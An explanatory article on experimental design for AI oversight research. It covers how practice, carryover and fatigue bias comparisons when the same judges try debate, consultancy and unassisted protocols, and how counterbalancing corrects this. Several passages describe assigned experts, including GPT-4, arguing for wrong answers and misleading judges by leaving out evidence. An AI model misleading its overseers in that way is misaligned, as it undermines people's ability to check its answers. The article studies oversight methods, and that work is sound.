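# Order and carryover effects when the same judges try several AI oversight protocols

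## Why do researchers test the same judges under several oversight protocols?

Order effects are changes in how well a person performs a task caused by when they do it or what they did before. They matter in research on overseeing artificial intelligence because experiments often ask the same people to judge answers under several procedures. For example, a judge might spend one week deciding questions after reading debates between two experts, and the next week deciding similar questions after talking to a single expert, which researchers call consultancy. If the judge gets 75% right in the first week and 80% in the second, the improvement may have come from consultancy being the better aid, from the judge growing used to the task, or from the judge having learned during the debates how experts mislead and applied this to the consultant. We cannot tell which of these happened from the two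 scores alone.

Such experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check well themselves. Developers already train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training rewards answers for sounding true. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024; LLMs are large language models) describes scalable oversight as the search for training procedures that use the growing abilities of AI to help people give accurate feedback, even to systems more capable than they are. To study this now, experimenters often create the gap in ability artificially. They choose questions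 with known answers, give the experts information that the judge lacks, and count how often the judge still picks the right answer.

### Debate, consultancy and the unassisted condition

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for helping a judge evaluate an answer that is hard to check alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared two such protocols with human participants at New York University. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts could read but the judges could not. An invented example is "Why does the captain turn the ship around?" One answer is that the ship is low on fuel. The correct answer is that the captain no longer trusts the navigator.

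In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge decides. The expert on the fuel side quotes a line in which the captain worries about a gauge. The opponent quotes the next line, in which the gauge reads full. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that sustaining a lie would be harder than refuting it when the opponent knows as much as the liar. Michael and colleagues let each debater write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and let the judge decide when to end the debate.

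In consultancy, one expert argues for a single randomly assigned answer, which is correct about half the time. A consultant assigned the fuel answer quotes the line about the fretting and leaves out the one about the full gauge, so the judge has to think to ask what the gauge read. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. They designed the protocol as a worst case of training on human feedback, with no opponent and no guarantee of honesty. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design.

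In the unassisted condition, the judge sees only the question about the captain and the two answers, with no expert arguments, and guesses. This condition measures how well a judge can do with general knowledge and the wording of the question. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call it the naive baseline in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton and colleagues call it direct question-answering, as does *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a later study with language-model judges. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where language models played the experts, human judges reached 60% accuracy unassisted, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate, although the unassisted figure comes from a later, separate batch of questions.

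Researchers comparing these protocols can have each judge work under every protocol (a within-subject design) or under only one (a between-subject design). Khan and colleagues used the same 21 judges throughout, and Michael and colleagues drew the judges for all their conditions from one pool of 19 people, though not in equal measure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead collected 507 human decisions across five experiments and showed each participant a single debate to avoid "cross-debate contamination effects". Experimental economists have traditionally used between-subject designs, but *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a paper on the choice between the two, argues that researchers should weigh their merits case by case.

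### Reasons for reusing judges

People seem to differ considerably in how well they judge. Average accuracy in the New York University debates between human experts was 84%, but the better half of the judges all reached at least 90%, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. Part of that spread must be luck, because 154 debates shared among at most 19 judges leaves few for each. But real differences in skill can distort comparisons between small groups. If the skill of twenty judges has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and an experimenter splits them at random into two groups of ten, the difference in average skill between the groups has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. That is nearly half the ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy that Michael and colleagues reported.

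When the same judges try every protocol, each judge serves as their own comparison. Suppose one judge scores 95% with debate and 85% with consultancy, and another scores 75% and 65%. The judges are twenty points apart, but both score ten points higher with debate, and subtracting each judge's consultancy score from their debate score removes the difference in skill. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the general argument that this design takes differences between people out of the error against which the experimenter tests an effect. Researchers usually need more judges to get the same precision from separate groups.

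A judge who has learned the answer to a question, such as why the captain turned the ship around, cannot judge that question again. Michael and colleagues went further and let each participant judge only one question per story, so that nothing learned in one session could affect another. Judges who serve as their own comparison therefore judge different questions under each protocol, and the experimenter has to make sure that one protocol does not get the easier ones.

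Reusing judges also saves time and money on preparation. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on 24 questions. They used a second week, with another 24 questions, to filter the group, after which 21 workers remained. These workers then practised giving well-calibrated confidence ratings for an hour or two. If all 30 completed both weeks, they made 1,440 judgements before the main test, which produced 953. The project took over a thousand hours of judges' time. Preparing a judge takes about the same time and money whether they go on to work under one protocol or four, so it makes sense to collect as much data as possible from each judge.

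Specialists cost even more. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to rate the quality of professional work, reports typical pay of $100 to $150 an hour for annotators recruited through the company Snorkel AI. The pool of suitable participants is also limited. At New York University, for example, 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

### Period effects, carryover and differential carryover

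Subtracting one of a judge's scores from the other removes the effects of whatever stays constant in that judge, but not the effects of anything that changes between the first week and the second.

A period effect is a change in performance caused by when a task is done, regardless of which protocol came before it. By the second week, our judge knows where the buttons are and misreads fewer questions, and would have improved in the same way if the first week had been spent on consultancies instead of debates. Fatigue is also a period effect, but it makes performance worse.

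Carryover is the effect of an earlier protocol on a judge's performance under a later one. After watching debaters catch each other quoting only half a passage, our judge now asks the consultant for the sentence that follows every quotation. The judge would not have learned to do that from a week of unassisted guessing.

Differential carryover is carryover that differs in size or direction depending on which protocol came first. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* describes an experiment in which half the participants learn deep breathing before a control condition without it, and the other half take the conditions in reverse. Those who learn the technique first may keep using it in the control condition without noticing, even when the experimenter tells them not to, while those who start with the control condition have no technique to carry over.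 Similarly, judges who learn during debates to ask for the next sentence might do much better against a lone consultant, whereas a week with consultants might help them little in debates, where an opponent already does the checking. Giving half the judges the reverse order balances out a steady period effect, but the measured difference between protocols still includes any unequal carryover.

Textbooks differ in their terminology. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Carryover Effects and Counterbalancing* (2015) counts practice and fatigue as types of carryover, and the glossary of McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* uses "differential transfer" for differential carryover. The narrower terms are more useful here because the effects have different remedies.

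Researchers know that judges learn, and they have handled it in opposite ways. Michael and colleagues showed the judge the correct answer after every session so that judges would adjust their strategy and become as effective as possible. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after training, expressly to reduce learning. Withholding the answers probably slows learning without stopping it, because a judge can learn a debater's tricks from the transcript alone. Greenwald points out that receiving only one treatment is also a context, so a between-subject design doesn't put judges in a neutral state either.

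The order of protocols is separate from the order of speeches within a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carryover from another protocol cannot explain that gap, because each participant used only one protocol. Differences between the stories might explain some of it, because each story had only one speaking order, with the true side first in two of the four stories and second in the other two.

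Other evidence on speaking order is mixed. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had found an advantage for the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues, using language models as judges, found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns. Experimenters can address speaking-order effects within each debate by varying who speaks first or having both sides write at once. Neither step addresses any effect that a week of judging debates has on how a judge handles a later consultancy.

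### Language models as judges

Many experiments now use a weaker language model as the judge in place of a human overseer. Kenton and colleagues did this to save money and time, and ran nine tasks of 128 questions each, with about five million model calls. If the model keeps no memory between questions, the order of protocols doesn't matter, because each question starts from the same state. The experimenter can give the same model the question about the captain as a debate, as a consultancy and with no help, in any order.

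While preparing their debates, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every version of each debate "with a fresh context", so they could compare a model's verdict on a manipulated debate with its verdict on the original. A person could not have provided that comparison, because they would already have read the story's arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, similarly had model judges assess claims that people had judged, under identical conditions.

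Having no memory of earlier judgments protects a model judge from carryover, but an experimenter can lose this protection by putting several judgments in one context. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another in a shared context, and repeated this 200 times with the proposals in shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Two models from other companies showed a similar pattern. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of how reliable model judges are, treats drift over time and carryover as possible confounders of its own first experiment, and balances the order of calls in a follow-up.

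Researchers also cannot simply replace human judges with models, because they want to know whether people can oversee AI, and the two kinds of judge produce different results. Khan and colleagues found that humans were more accurate than model judges under every protocol; in consultancy, humans were 78% accurate and models 54%. Carro and colleagues found that a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but in most settings debate did not help weaker language models by a comparable amount, and it sometimes lowered their accuracy.

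## What can a judge carry from one protocol to the next?

A person remembers the last protocol when starting the next, unlike a language model with a cleared context. Judges may carry over general skill at weighing evidence, strategies that suit one protocol, beliefs about how often experts lie, and knowledge of the questions or stories. They may also miss help they had come to rely on, grow tired or bored, or guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Michael and colleagues saw their judges develop strategies and turn against debaters caught lying, but did not measure how much this changed accuracy under the next protocol. Evidence for the other effects comes mostly from other tasks, such as solving puzzles, spotting fake news and examining patients.

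### Skill and strategy

Some of what a judge learns is useful under any protocol. In the New York University experiments, the judge had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so it helped to know what such writers tend to have in mind and what mistakes they make. A judge who learns this during debates will use it in consultancies, and vice versa, so judges will tend to do better under whichever protocol comes second. They will also do better in an unassisted condition at the end, which makes the earlier help look less useful than it was.

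Practice can have a large effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people arranged six objects in order by following five rules, and saw the solution after each puzzle. The 75 participants who never used AI help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute in a short first phase. In the final phase, after 20 more minutes of practice, they placed 3.86, which is 90% more. Judging also involves fitting clues together, but the accuracy of oversight judges might improve much less, because nobody was trying to mislead the puzzle solvers and their score rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

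Other habits suit one protocol better than another. In a debate, the judge can leave much of the checking to the opponent. If one debater says that the ship is low on fuel and the other doesn't dispute it, the judge has some reason to believe it. Debaters quoted less of the story per round than consultants did, and Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a claim needs less evidence when an opponent could dispute it and doesn't. A consultancy has no opponent, so a judge who keeps this habit will believe too much. A judge used to debates may also end a consultancy too soon, since debates between human experts averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0.

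Judging debates first could also prepare a judge for consultancies, for example by teaching them to ask for the next sentence, so it is hard to predict whether this order would raise or lower the consultancy score. Putting consultancy first should matter less, because a judge who has learned to question a lone expert closely (the New York participants traded tips for doing so) would mainly make the debate longer. Neither habit would help much in an unassisted condition, which has no expert to question or believe.

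The New York participants also served as experts. Someone who has just argued for the fuel answer while keeping quiet about the full gauge has learned how a consultant misleads. Carryover can come from arguing as well as judging, so a list of the sessions a person has judged may not cover all their practice.

### Beliefs about experts and knowledge of the material

In both debates and consultancies, about half the experts that judges meet are arguing for the wrong answer. Debaters expose each other's lies, but a judge may not notice a consultant's lie until seeing the correct answer. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, yet the judges typically decided strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

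A judge who brings this norm from debates to consultancies will be quicker to reject a consultant who gets something wrong. That helps when the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer, but honest consultants also make mistakes, for example by misreading the story. Suppose the extra suspicion raises accuracy by ten points with dishonest consultants and lowers it by ten points with honest ones. Overall accuracy stays the same because the two are equally common, so an experimenter who looks only at overall accuracy will miss the change.

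A judge who starts with consultancies may arrive at the debates distrusting experts. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the New York judges 40% of the time, and the judges learned after each session whether they had been deceived. Distrust probably does little harm in a debate, because the judge has to choose between two experts and can distrust both equally. It shouldn't affect an unassisted condition at all.

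What judges learn about lying also depends on who the experts are. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have lied badly enough for judges to tell that its answer was wrong. A judge who concludes from such sessions that lies are easy to spot could be overconfident with a skilled human consultant.

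Judges can also carry over knowledge of the material, since what they learn from one question can help with a related one. Carro and colleagues report that a debate's benefit extended to related subtopics, where human accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for transfer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on claims about COVID-19, so a fact about vaccines from one session could have helped in another.

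Knowledge carried over from an earlier protocol favours the later one, whether that is debate or consultancy. It should help most in an unassisted condition, where the judge has little else to go on. If questions shared a story, a consultancy would also leave the judge knowing more of the text than a debate would, since human consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates 3.5%. The New York study largely prevented this carryover by allowing only one question per story.

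### Asymmetrical transfer

Psychologists also call differential carryover "asymmetrical transfer." E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman drew attention to it in 1966 as an unwanted effect in experiments with balanced orders. In 1982, Poulton applied the idea to strategies that people may pick up in one condition of a thinking experiment and keep using in the next.

*Carryover Effects*, a statistics teaching page, gives an invented example of symmetric carryover. People score 8 under one condition if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. Under the other condition, they score 5 and 7. Coming second adds two points in both conditions, so the gap between them is three points in either position. If the higher-scoring condition were debate and the other were consultancy, but practice with consultancy had no effect on debate scores, debate would score 8 in either position. Its lead would be three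 points when each protocol comes first, but only one point when each comes second.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an earlier condition changed the result of a later one. Liu and colleagues recruited 201 people to answer reading-comprehension test questions. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 available and then three without it, while a control group answered all eight alone. Among the 168 people who remained after exclusions, the AI group solved 76% of the last three questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

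An experimenter who tested people with AI first and then without it would have recorded an unassisted score of 76% instead of the controls' 89%, adding 13 points to the apparent benefit of AI. Some of that gap may come from practice that the controls got and the other group missed. Testing people without AI first would distort the comparison much less, because working alone for a few minutes is unlikely to stop anyone from using an assistant that supplies the answer.

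### Help that is later withdrawn

The same thing could happen with oversight protocols. If judges have come to rely on expert arguments, an unassisted condition at the end will make debate and consultancy look more helpful than they are. Consultancy scores may also suffer when consultancy follows debate, because judges lose the opponent who checked the other debater's arguments. Judges who start with consultancy gain that help when they move to debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, describes consultancy as a setting that could induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. This habit should do less damage in a later debate, because a judge cannot defer to two debaters who disagree.

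How much people lose seems to depend on what the help did for them. In a larger experiment with fractions, Liu, Christian and colleagues found that people solved 71% of the final problems after losing the AI, compared with 77% for controls. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although their pretest scores were similar. Debaters and consultants supply arguments and quotations and leave the decision to the judge. That is closer to giving hints than answers, although a judge can treat a consultant's argument as the answer.

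Wu and colleagues found a weaker effect in a puzzle task. They randomly assigned people to work without AI, with cheap AI help or with more expensive AI help. Each request for help cost points and revealed the position of one object. From the first phase to the last, performance rose by 1.95 correct objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between no AI and cheap help was only suggestive (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI. An oversight experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference in speed.

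Judging whether news is real is closer to an oversight judge's task. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over a month. In each of three sessions, participants rated headlines with images as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then rated new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the drop was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about level, whereas it would have risen if participants had become more inclined to answer "real".

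It is unclear whether reliance caused the fall, because no control group rated the same news for a month without AI. Accuracy measured at the start of each session, before participants had spoken to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues interpret the sharper decline after AI use as a sign of short-term dependency or fatigue. Either could affect an unassisted condition that directly follows an assisted protocol.

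The chatbot also differed from a consultant in that it argued for the correct verdict, and the researchers had removed the items it misclassified. Participants who started out wrong were therefore right to change their minds, which they did in 81% of conversations. A judge who always defers to a consultant is right only about half the time. If judges see the correct answers, they have good reason to stop deferring, so consultancy may produce less reliance than a chatbot that is nearly always right.

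Studies in schools and hospitals involve tasks less similar to judging. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. After losing unrestricted access to GPT-4, students got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. A version of GPT-4 with safeguards largely avoided this harm. The students were trying to learn mathematics and seem to have let GPT-4 do the practice for them. Oversight judges are not trying to learn a school subject, so we can infer little about judging from the size of this effect.

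In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI to help find growths in the colon performed without it. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before their exposure to AI to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

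People can easily overlook something important when looking for a growth, as they can when looking for a missing quotation. But the colonoscopy study was observational, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings. There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's results reassuring. The randomised reading experiment is better evidence that losing help can lower performance within a single session, which is closer to the timescale of an oversight experiment.

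### Fatigue, boredom and guesses about the experiment

Fatigue is a period effect if every protocol tires judges equally. *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, another statistics teaching page, gives the example of reading colour names and naming colours, where practice, tiredness and boredom should be about the same in either order. Debate and consultancy are less alike. The New York judges agreed that consultancies with human experts felt considerably harder than debates, and these consultancies also took more rounds. Judges may therefore be more tired when they start debate after consultancy than when they start consultancy after debate. This would lower debate scores in the first order more than consultancy scores in the second.

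Tired judges might also end sessions too early. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. Michael and colleagues think the effort of judging another round may have discouraged judges from continuing. They do not report whether this happened more often late in a sitting, so a link with fatigue is only a guess. Judging without assistance requires less reading, so tiredness should affect it less, but bored judges may guess carelessly.

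Merely expecting a long task does not seem to change how people reason. Thompson and Campbell, in *A Power Struggle*, gave people logic problems in which a conclusion could be believable but invalid, or valid but hard to believe. The number of problems participants expected did not change the effect of believability or validity. The task resembles judging in that a plausible conclusion can mislead people. But the result doesn't rule out fatigue from actually working through many problems.

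Judges who try two protocols can also see what the experimenter is comparing. If they guess that debate is supposed to win, they may try harder in debates. They might notice the comparison only when the second protocol begins, and would then put less effort into consultancies that follow debates, or more effort into debates that follow consultancies. Both orders make debate look better, so reversing the order for half the judges would not remove the bias. If the unassisted condition comes last, judges may recognise it as the baseline and make little effort, which would make both debate and consultancy look more helpful than they are. Six of the 19 participants at New York University belonged to the research team and already knew what the study was about. The published results show no sign that this affected their verdicts, but Michael and colleagues did not design the study to test for it.

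### Runs of similar verdicts

A judge's last few verdicts can affect the next one even if the protocol stays the same. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined asylum decisions, loan reviews and baseball umpires' calls. In all three, a decision in one direction made the next more likely to go the other way, regardless of the merits of the cases. The paper's main explanation is that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. After granting asylum several times in a row, for example, a judge may feel that the next case probably deserves refusal.

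Chen and colleagues found that the effect was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced decision-makers, when incentives for accuracy were weaker, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weak because the one before it was strong. Li and Ding's language models showed a similar pattern when they accepted or rejected research proposals in a shared context. None of this evidence comes from human oversight judges, but those judges also often decide similar questions in quick succession with little experience of the task.

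Consultancy seems especially open to this error, because in each verdict the judge either believes or rejects a single expert. If consultants are honest half the time at random, a judge who sees eight of them has a 73% chance of meeting three honest or three dishonest ones in a row. After rejecting three in a row, the judge may believe the fourth because an honest one seems due. In a debate, the judge always believes one expert and rejects the other, so these runs can't occur, although a judge might still try to balance verdicts between the first and second answer. The error could therefore lower accuracy more in consultancy than in debate. A run of rejected consultants might also affect the first debate that follows, but the effect probably wouldn't last, since the judge is no longer deciding whether to believe a lone expert.

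## How does order bias a comparison, and what does counterbalancing remove?

All the ways in which one protocol can affect the next enter a judge's score together, and it helps to write the score as a sum:

score = skill + period effect + protocol effect + carryover + noise

Skill is how well the judge does in general. The period effect and carryover are both zero in the first period. After that, carryover depends on the current protocol and the one before it. Noise covers everything else, such as lucky guesses.

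Let D and C be the protocol effects of debate and consultancy, and let P be the period effect. Let *a* be the carryover from consultancy to a later debate, and *b* the carryover from debate to a later consultancy. A judge who starts with debate scores skill + D in the first period and skill + C + P + *b* in the second, plus noise. Subtracting the consultancy score from the debate score removes the judge's skill. Doing the same for a judge who starts with consultancy gives two different answers, apart from noise:

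debate first: (D − C) − P − *b*

consultancy first: (D − C) + P + *a*

An experimenter who uses only one order gets the true difference mixed with practice and carryover. Recruiting more judges doesn't help, because it reduces only the noise. If half the judges take each order, the average of the two answers is:

both orders: (D − C) + (*a* − *b*)/2

The period effect cancels out because it counts against debate in one order and in its favour in the other. Carryover also cancels out if *a* and *b* are equal. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a course page on trials in which patients switch treatments, makes the same point. If *a* and *b* differ, half the difference remains in the result, however many judges take part.

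### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that judges with no earlier experience get 80% right with debate and 74% with consultancy, so the true gap is six points. Practice adds four points in the second period. Doing consultancy first adds six points to a judge's debate score, and doing debate first adds two points to the consultancy score.

| Order | Debate score | Consultancy score | Measured gap |
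|---|---|---|---|
| Debate first | 80 | 74 + 4 + 2 = 80 | 0 |
| Consultancy first | 80 + 4 + 6 = 90 | 74 | 16 |
| Both orders, averaged | 85 | 77 | 8 |
| First periods only | 80 | 74 | 6 |

An experimenter who always ran debate first would conclude that it has no advantage, while one who always ran consultancy first would see an advantage almost three times its true size. Balancing the orders reduces the error to two points, half the difference between the two carryover terms. Using only the first periods gives the right answer on average, but the result is noisier because it uses half the data and compares different judges with each other.

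Even large carryover does not bias the average if it is the same in both directions. If debate also added six points to a later consultancy, the gap would be −4 with debate first and 16 with consultancy first, and the average would be the true six. The balanced design would show consultancy ahead only if debate helped a later consultancy by over 12 points more than consultancy helped a later debate.

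The two orders also need equal weight. Suppose 12 of 20 judges start with consultancy and eight with debate, perhaps because some judges dropped out. Averaging all 20 gaps gives 9.6 points, because the practice effect no longer fully cancels. The experimenter can avoid this by averaging the gaps within each order and then taking the midpoint of the two averages, which is again eight points.

### Three or more protocols

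Judges can try debate (D), consultancy (C) and the unassisted condition (U) in six orders: DCU, DUC, CDU, CUD, UDC and UCD. If equal numbers of judges take each order, every protocol appears equally often in first, second and third place, and comes directly after each of the others equally often.

An experimenter could use only three orders, such as UCD, CDU and DUC. Each protocol still appears once in each position, so a steady period effect cancels. But debate comes directly after consultancy in two of the three orders, and consultancy never comes directly after debate. With the numbers from the example, these three orders give a gap of 10 points between debate and consultancy, while all six give about 7.3. Both figures assume that the unassisted condition leaves no carryover and that carryover comes only from the protocol immediately before.

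Four protocols have 24 possible orders, and most studies have too few judges to use them all. A Latin square needs only four orders, with each protocol once in every order and once in every position. Khan and colleagues used a Latin square to assign their judges. An ordinary Latin square can still have the same weakness as the three orders above. If the experimenter makes each new order by moving the first protocol to the end, each protocol has the same one right after it in three of the four orders.

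A Williams square avoids this. Documentation from the software company SAS credits Williams (1949) with the method for constructing it. The square below follows the pattern in Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*. The fourth protocol is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

| Judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unassisted | Consultancy | Debate | Open consultancy |
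| Group 2 | Consultancy | Open consultancy | Unassisted | Debate |
| Group 3 | Debate | Unassisted | Open consultancy | Consultancy |
| Group 4 | Open consultancy | Debate | Consultancy | Unassisted |

Each protocol directly follows every other protocol exactly once. For example, debate follows consultancy in group 1, the unassisted condition in group 2 and open consultancy in group 4. An even number of protocols needs one such square and an odd number needs two, so three protocols take six orders.

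According to Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects*, period effects cancel out of the comparison if every protocol appears equally often in each period, and overall differences between the groups that take different orders cancel out if every protocol appears equally often within each order. One group might, for example, contain better judges.

A Williams square doesn't fully remove unequal carryover, because no protocol follows itself. Suppose consultancy adds six points to whichever protocol comes next and debate adds two. Debate then gains six points when it follows consultancy, while consultancy gains only two when it follows debate. This biases the comparison in debate's favor by the four-point difference divided by the number of protocols, which is two points with two protocols, 1.3 with three and one with four.

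Letting each protocol also follow itself can remove this bias. For two protocols, Penn State gives a design with four orders of four periods each. With debate (D) and consultancy (C), the orders would be DCCD, CDDC, DDCC and CCDD. Debate and consultancy then receive the same mix of carryover, as long as each protocol has the same effect on whatever follows it. That may not hold for judges, because a habit of close questioning learned in consultancies might help differently in a debate than in another consultancy. If carryover arose only when judges switched protocols, and had the sizes in the worked example, this design would still overstate debate's advantage by 1.5 points.

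These designs also deal only with carryover from one period to the next. Penn State accepts this limit because designs that handle longer-lasting carryover are cumbersome, and because carryover into later periods is usually negligible if carryover into the next one is. The second reason is weaker when carryover into the next period is large. For example, a judge who learns in the first period to ask for the sentence that follows each quotation may still do so in the fourth.

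### Rotating the questions

Judges also need different questions under each protocol, and these may not be equally hard. Suppose an experimenter divides 40 questions into two sets, and the first is five points easier. If judges always get the easier set with debate, debate gains five points whichever protocol comes first, so reversing the order for half the judges doesn't remove the advantage.

One solution is to give every judge the first set in the first period and the second set in the second period. If the first set is easier, the judges who start with debate use debate on it, and those who start with consultancy use consultancy on it. The difference in difficulty then acts like a period effect and cancels along with the effect of practice.

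A problem remains if one question set suits one protocol better than the other. The second set might contain many questions that depend on a misleading quotation, which an opponent can correct but a lone consultant can leave uncorrected. Debate would then do unusually well in the second period, but the same would happen if judging consultancy first had prepared judges for debate. The experimenter can separate these explanations by using four groups of judges, one for each combination of protocol order and question-set order.

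In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared asking people to check an AI agent's work at chosen points along the way with asking them to check only at the end. Their 48 participants watched simulated agents shop online, edit images and play a cooking game, and corrected the agents' mistakes. The researchers used a Williams design for the order of the three kinds of task. Within each kind, participants tried both ways of checking back to back, and the researchers balanced which came first across the group.

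The content changed between the two trials. For example, one shopping trial involved office supplies and another involved fitness equipment. Mistakes came early, in the middle or late, and each participant also had one trial with no mistake so that they would not expect one every time. Checking along the way reduced the average task time from 265 seconds to 229.

But the mistake was in the same place in both trials of a pair. A participant who noticed this could have gone almost straight to it the second time. That would save more time when participants checked only at the end, because they had more steps to search. If participants did this, carryover was unequal, and the balanced result understates how much time the earlier checks save.

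### Interleaving and blocks

In the designs discussed so far, each judge finishes one protocol before starting the next. An experimenter can also interleave protocols, so that a debate might come after a consultancy and before an unassisted question.

Interleaving the protocols greatly reduces the bias from gradual practice and fatigue. Suppose a judge answers 40 questions and improves by 0.2 points with each one. If the judge does 20 debates and then 20 consultancies, the consultancies come 20 questions later on average, which raises their scores by four points, as in the worked example. If the judge alternates between the two, starting with a debate, the consultancies come only one question later on average, which raises their scores by 0.2 points. Repeating the pattern debate, consultancy, consultancy, debate removes the remaining 0.2 points. The period effect then cancels within each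 judge, so the result depends less on having equal numbers of judges in each order.

Interleaving can make carryover worse, however, because nearly all debates take place after the judge has seen a consultancy, compared with half under balanced blocks. If judges learned from each protocol within a question or two and remembered what they learned, almost every debate in the example would gain six points and almost every consultancy would gain two. The measured gap would be close to 10 points, compared with eight for balanced blocks. Habits that take longer to form would produce a smaller bias.

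Interleaving also leaves far fewer judgements free of carryover from another protocol. If 20 judges work in blocks of 20 questions, all 400 judgements in the first block are free of carryover. If the judges alternate between protocols from the start, only each judge's first judgement is, for a total of 20.

Interleaving has other effects that are harder to predict. Judges who keep switching may confuse the rules or forget that a consultant has no opponent. They also see from the start that the experimenter is comparing protocols. But interleaving breaks up long runs of consultancies, so a string of rejected consultants may have less influence on the next verdict.

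Blocks are probably safer when researchers expect one protocol to teach judges much more than the other, because they can still analyze the first block alone. Interleaving is more attractive for long sessions in which judges steadily improve or tire. Researchers can also balance the order of a few short blocks, which spreads practice across the protocols without making judges switch rules at every question.

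### Assumptions behind a causal estimate

The sum at the start of this section assumes that each effect adds to the others. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out more generally what must be true for a balanced experiment to give the average effect of a treatment. They define this effect as the average difference between the score each person would get with the treatment and the score they would get without it. For judges, this would be the difference between debate and consultancy when neither follows another protocol.

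In the first period, judges are randomly assigned to a protocol, so the comparison is the same as one between separate groups. It needs only the usual conditions, such as that the protocol one judge receives must not affect another judge's score. The New York University participants who traded tips may have violated that condition.

The second period requires three further assumptions. One is that average carryover is equal in both directions (*a* = *b* in the sum above), though it can differ for individual judges.

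Ho and Min illustrate unequal carryover with an invented opioid painkiller. People who take the placebo first carry nothing into the second period, but people who take the drug first go through painful withdrawal while on the placebo. In their story, regulators conclude that the drug increases pain. Ho and Min's own formula implies the opposite, because the withdrawal pain counts against the placebo and makes the drug look more effective than it is. Debate would likewise look more helpful than it is if judges who had come to rely on it did badly in a later unassisted condition.

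Another assumption is that the two groups are still comparable when the second period begins, apart from differences the researchers have measured and can adjust for. The first treatment might have lasting effects on people's behavior. In one of Ho and Min's examples, people on a diabetes drug start to exercise more, and the exercise keeps lowering their blood sugar after they stop taking the drug.

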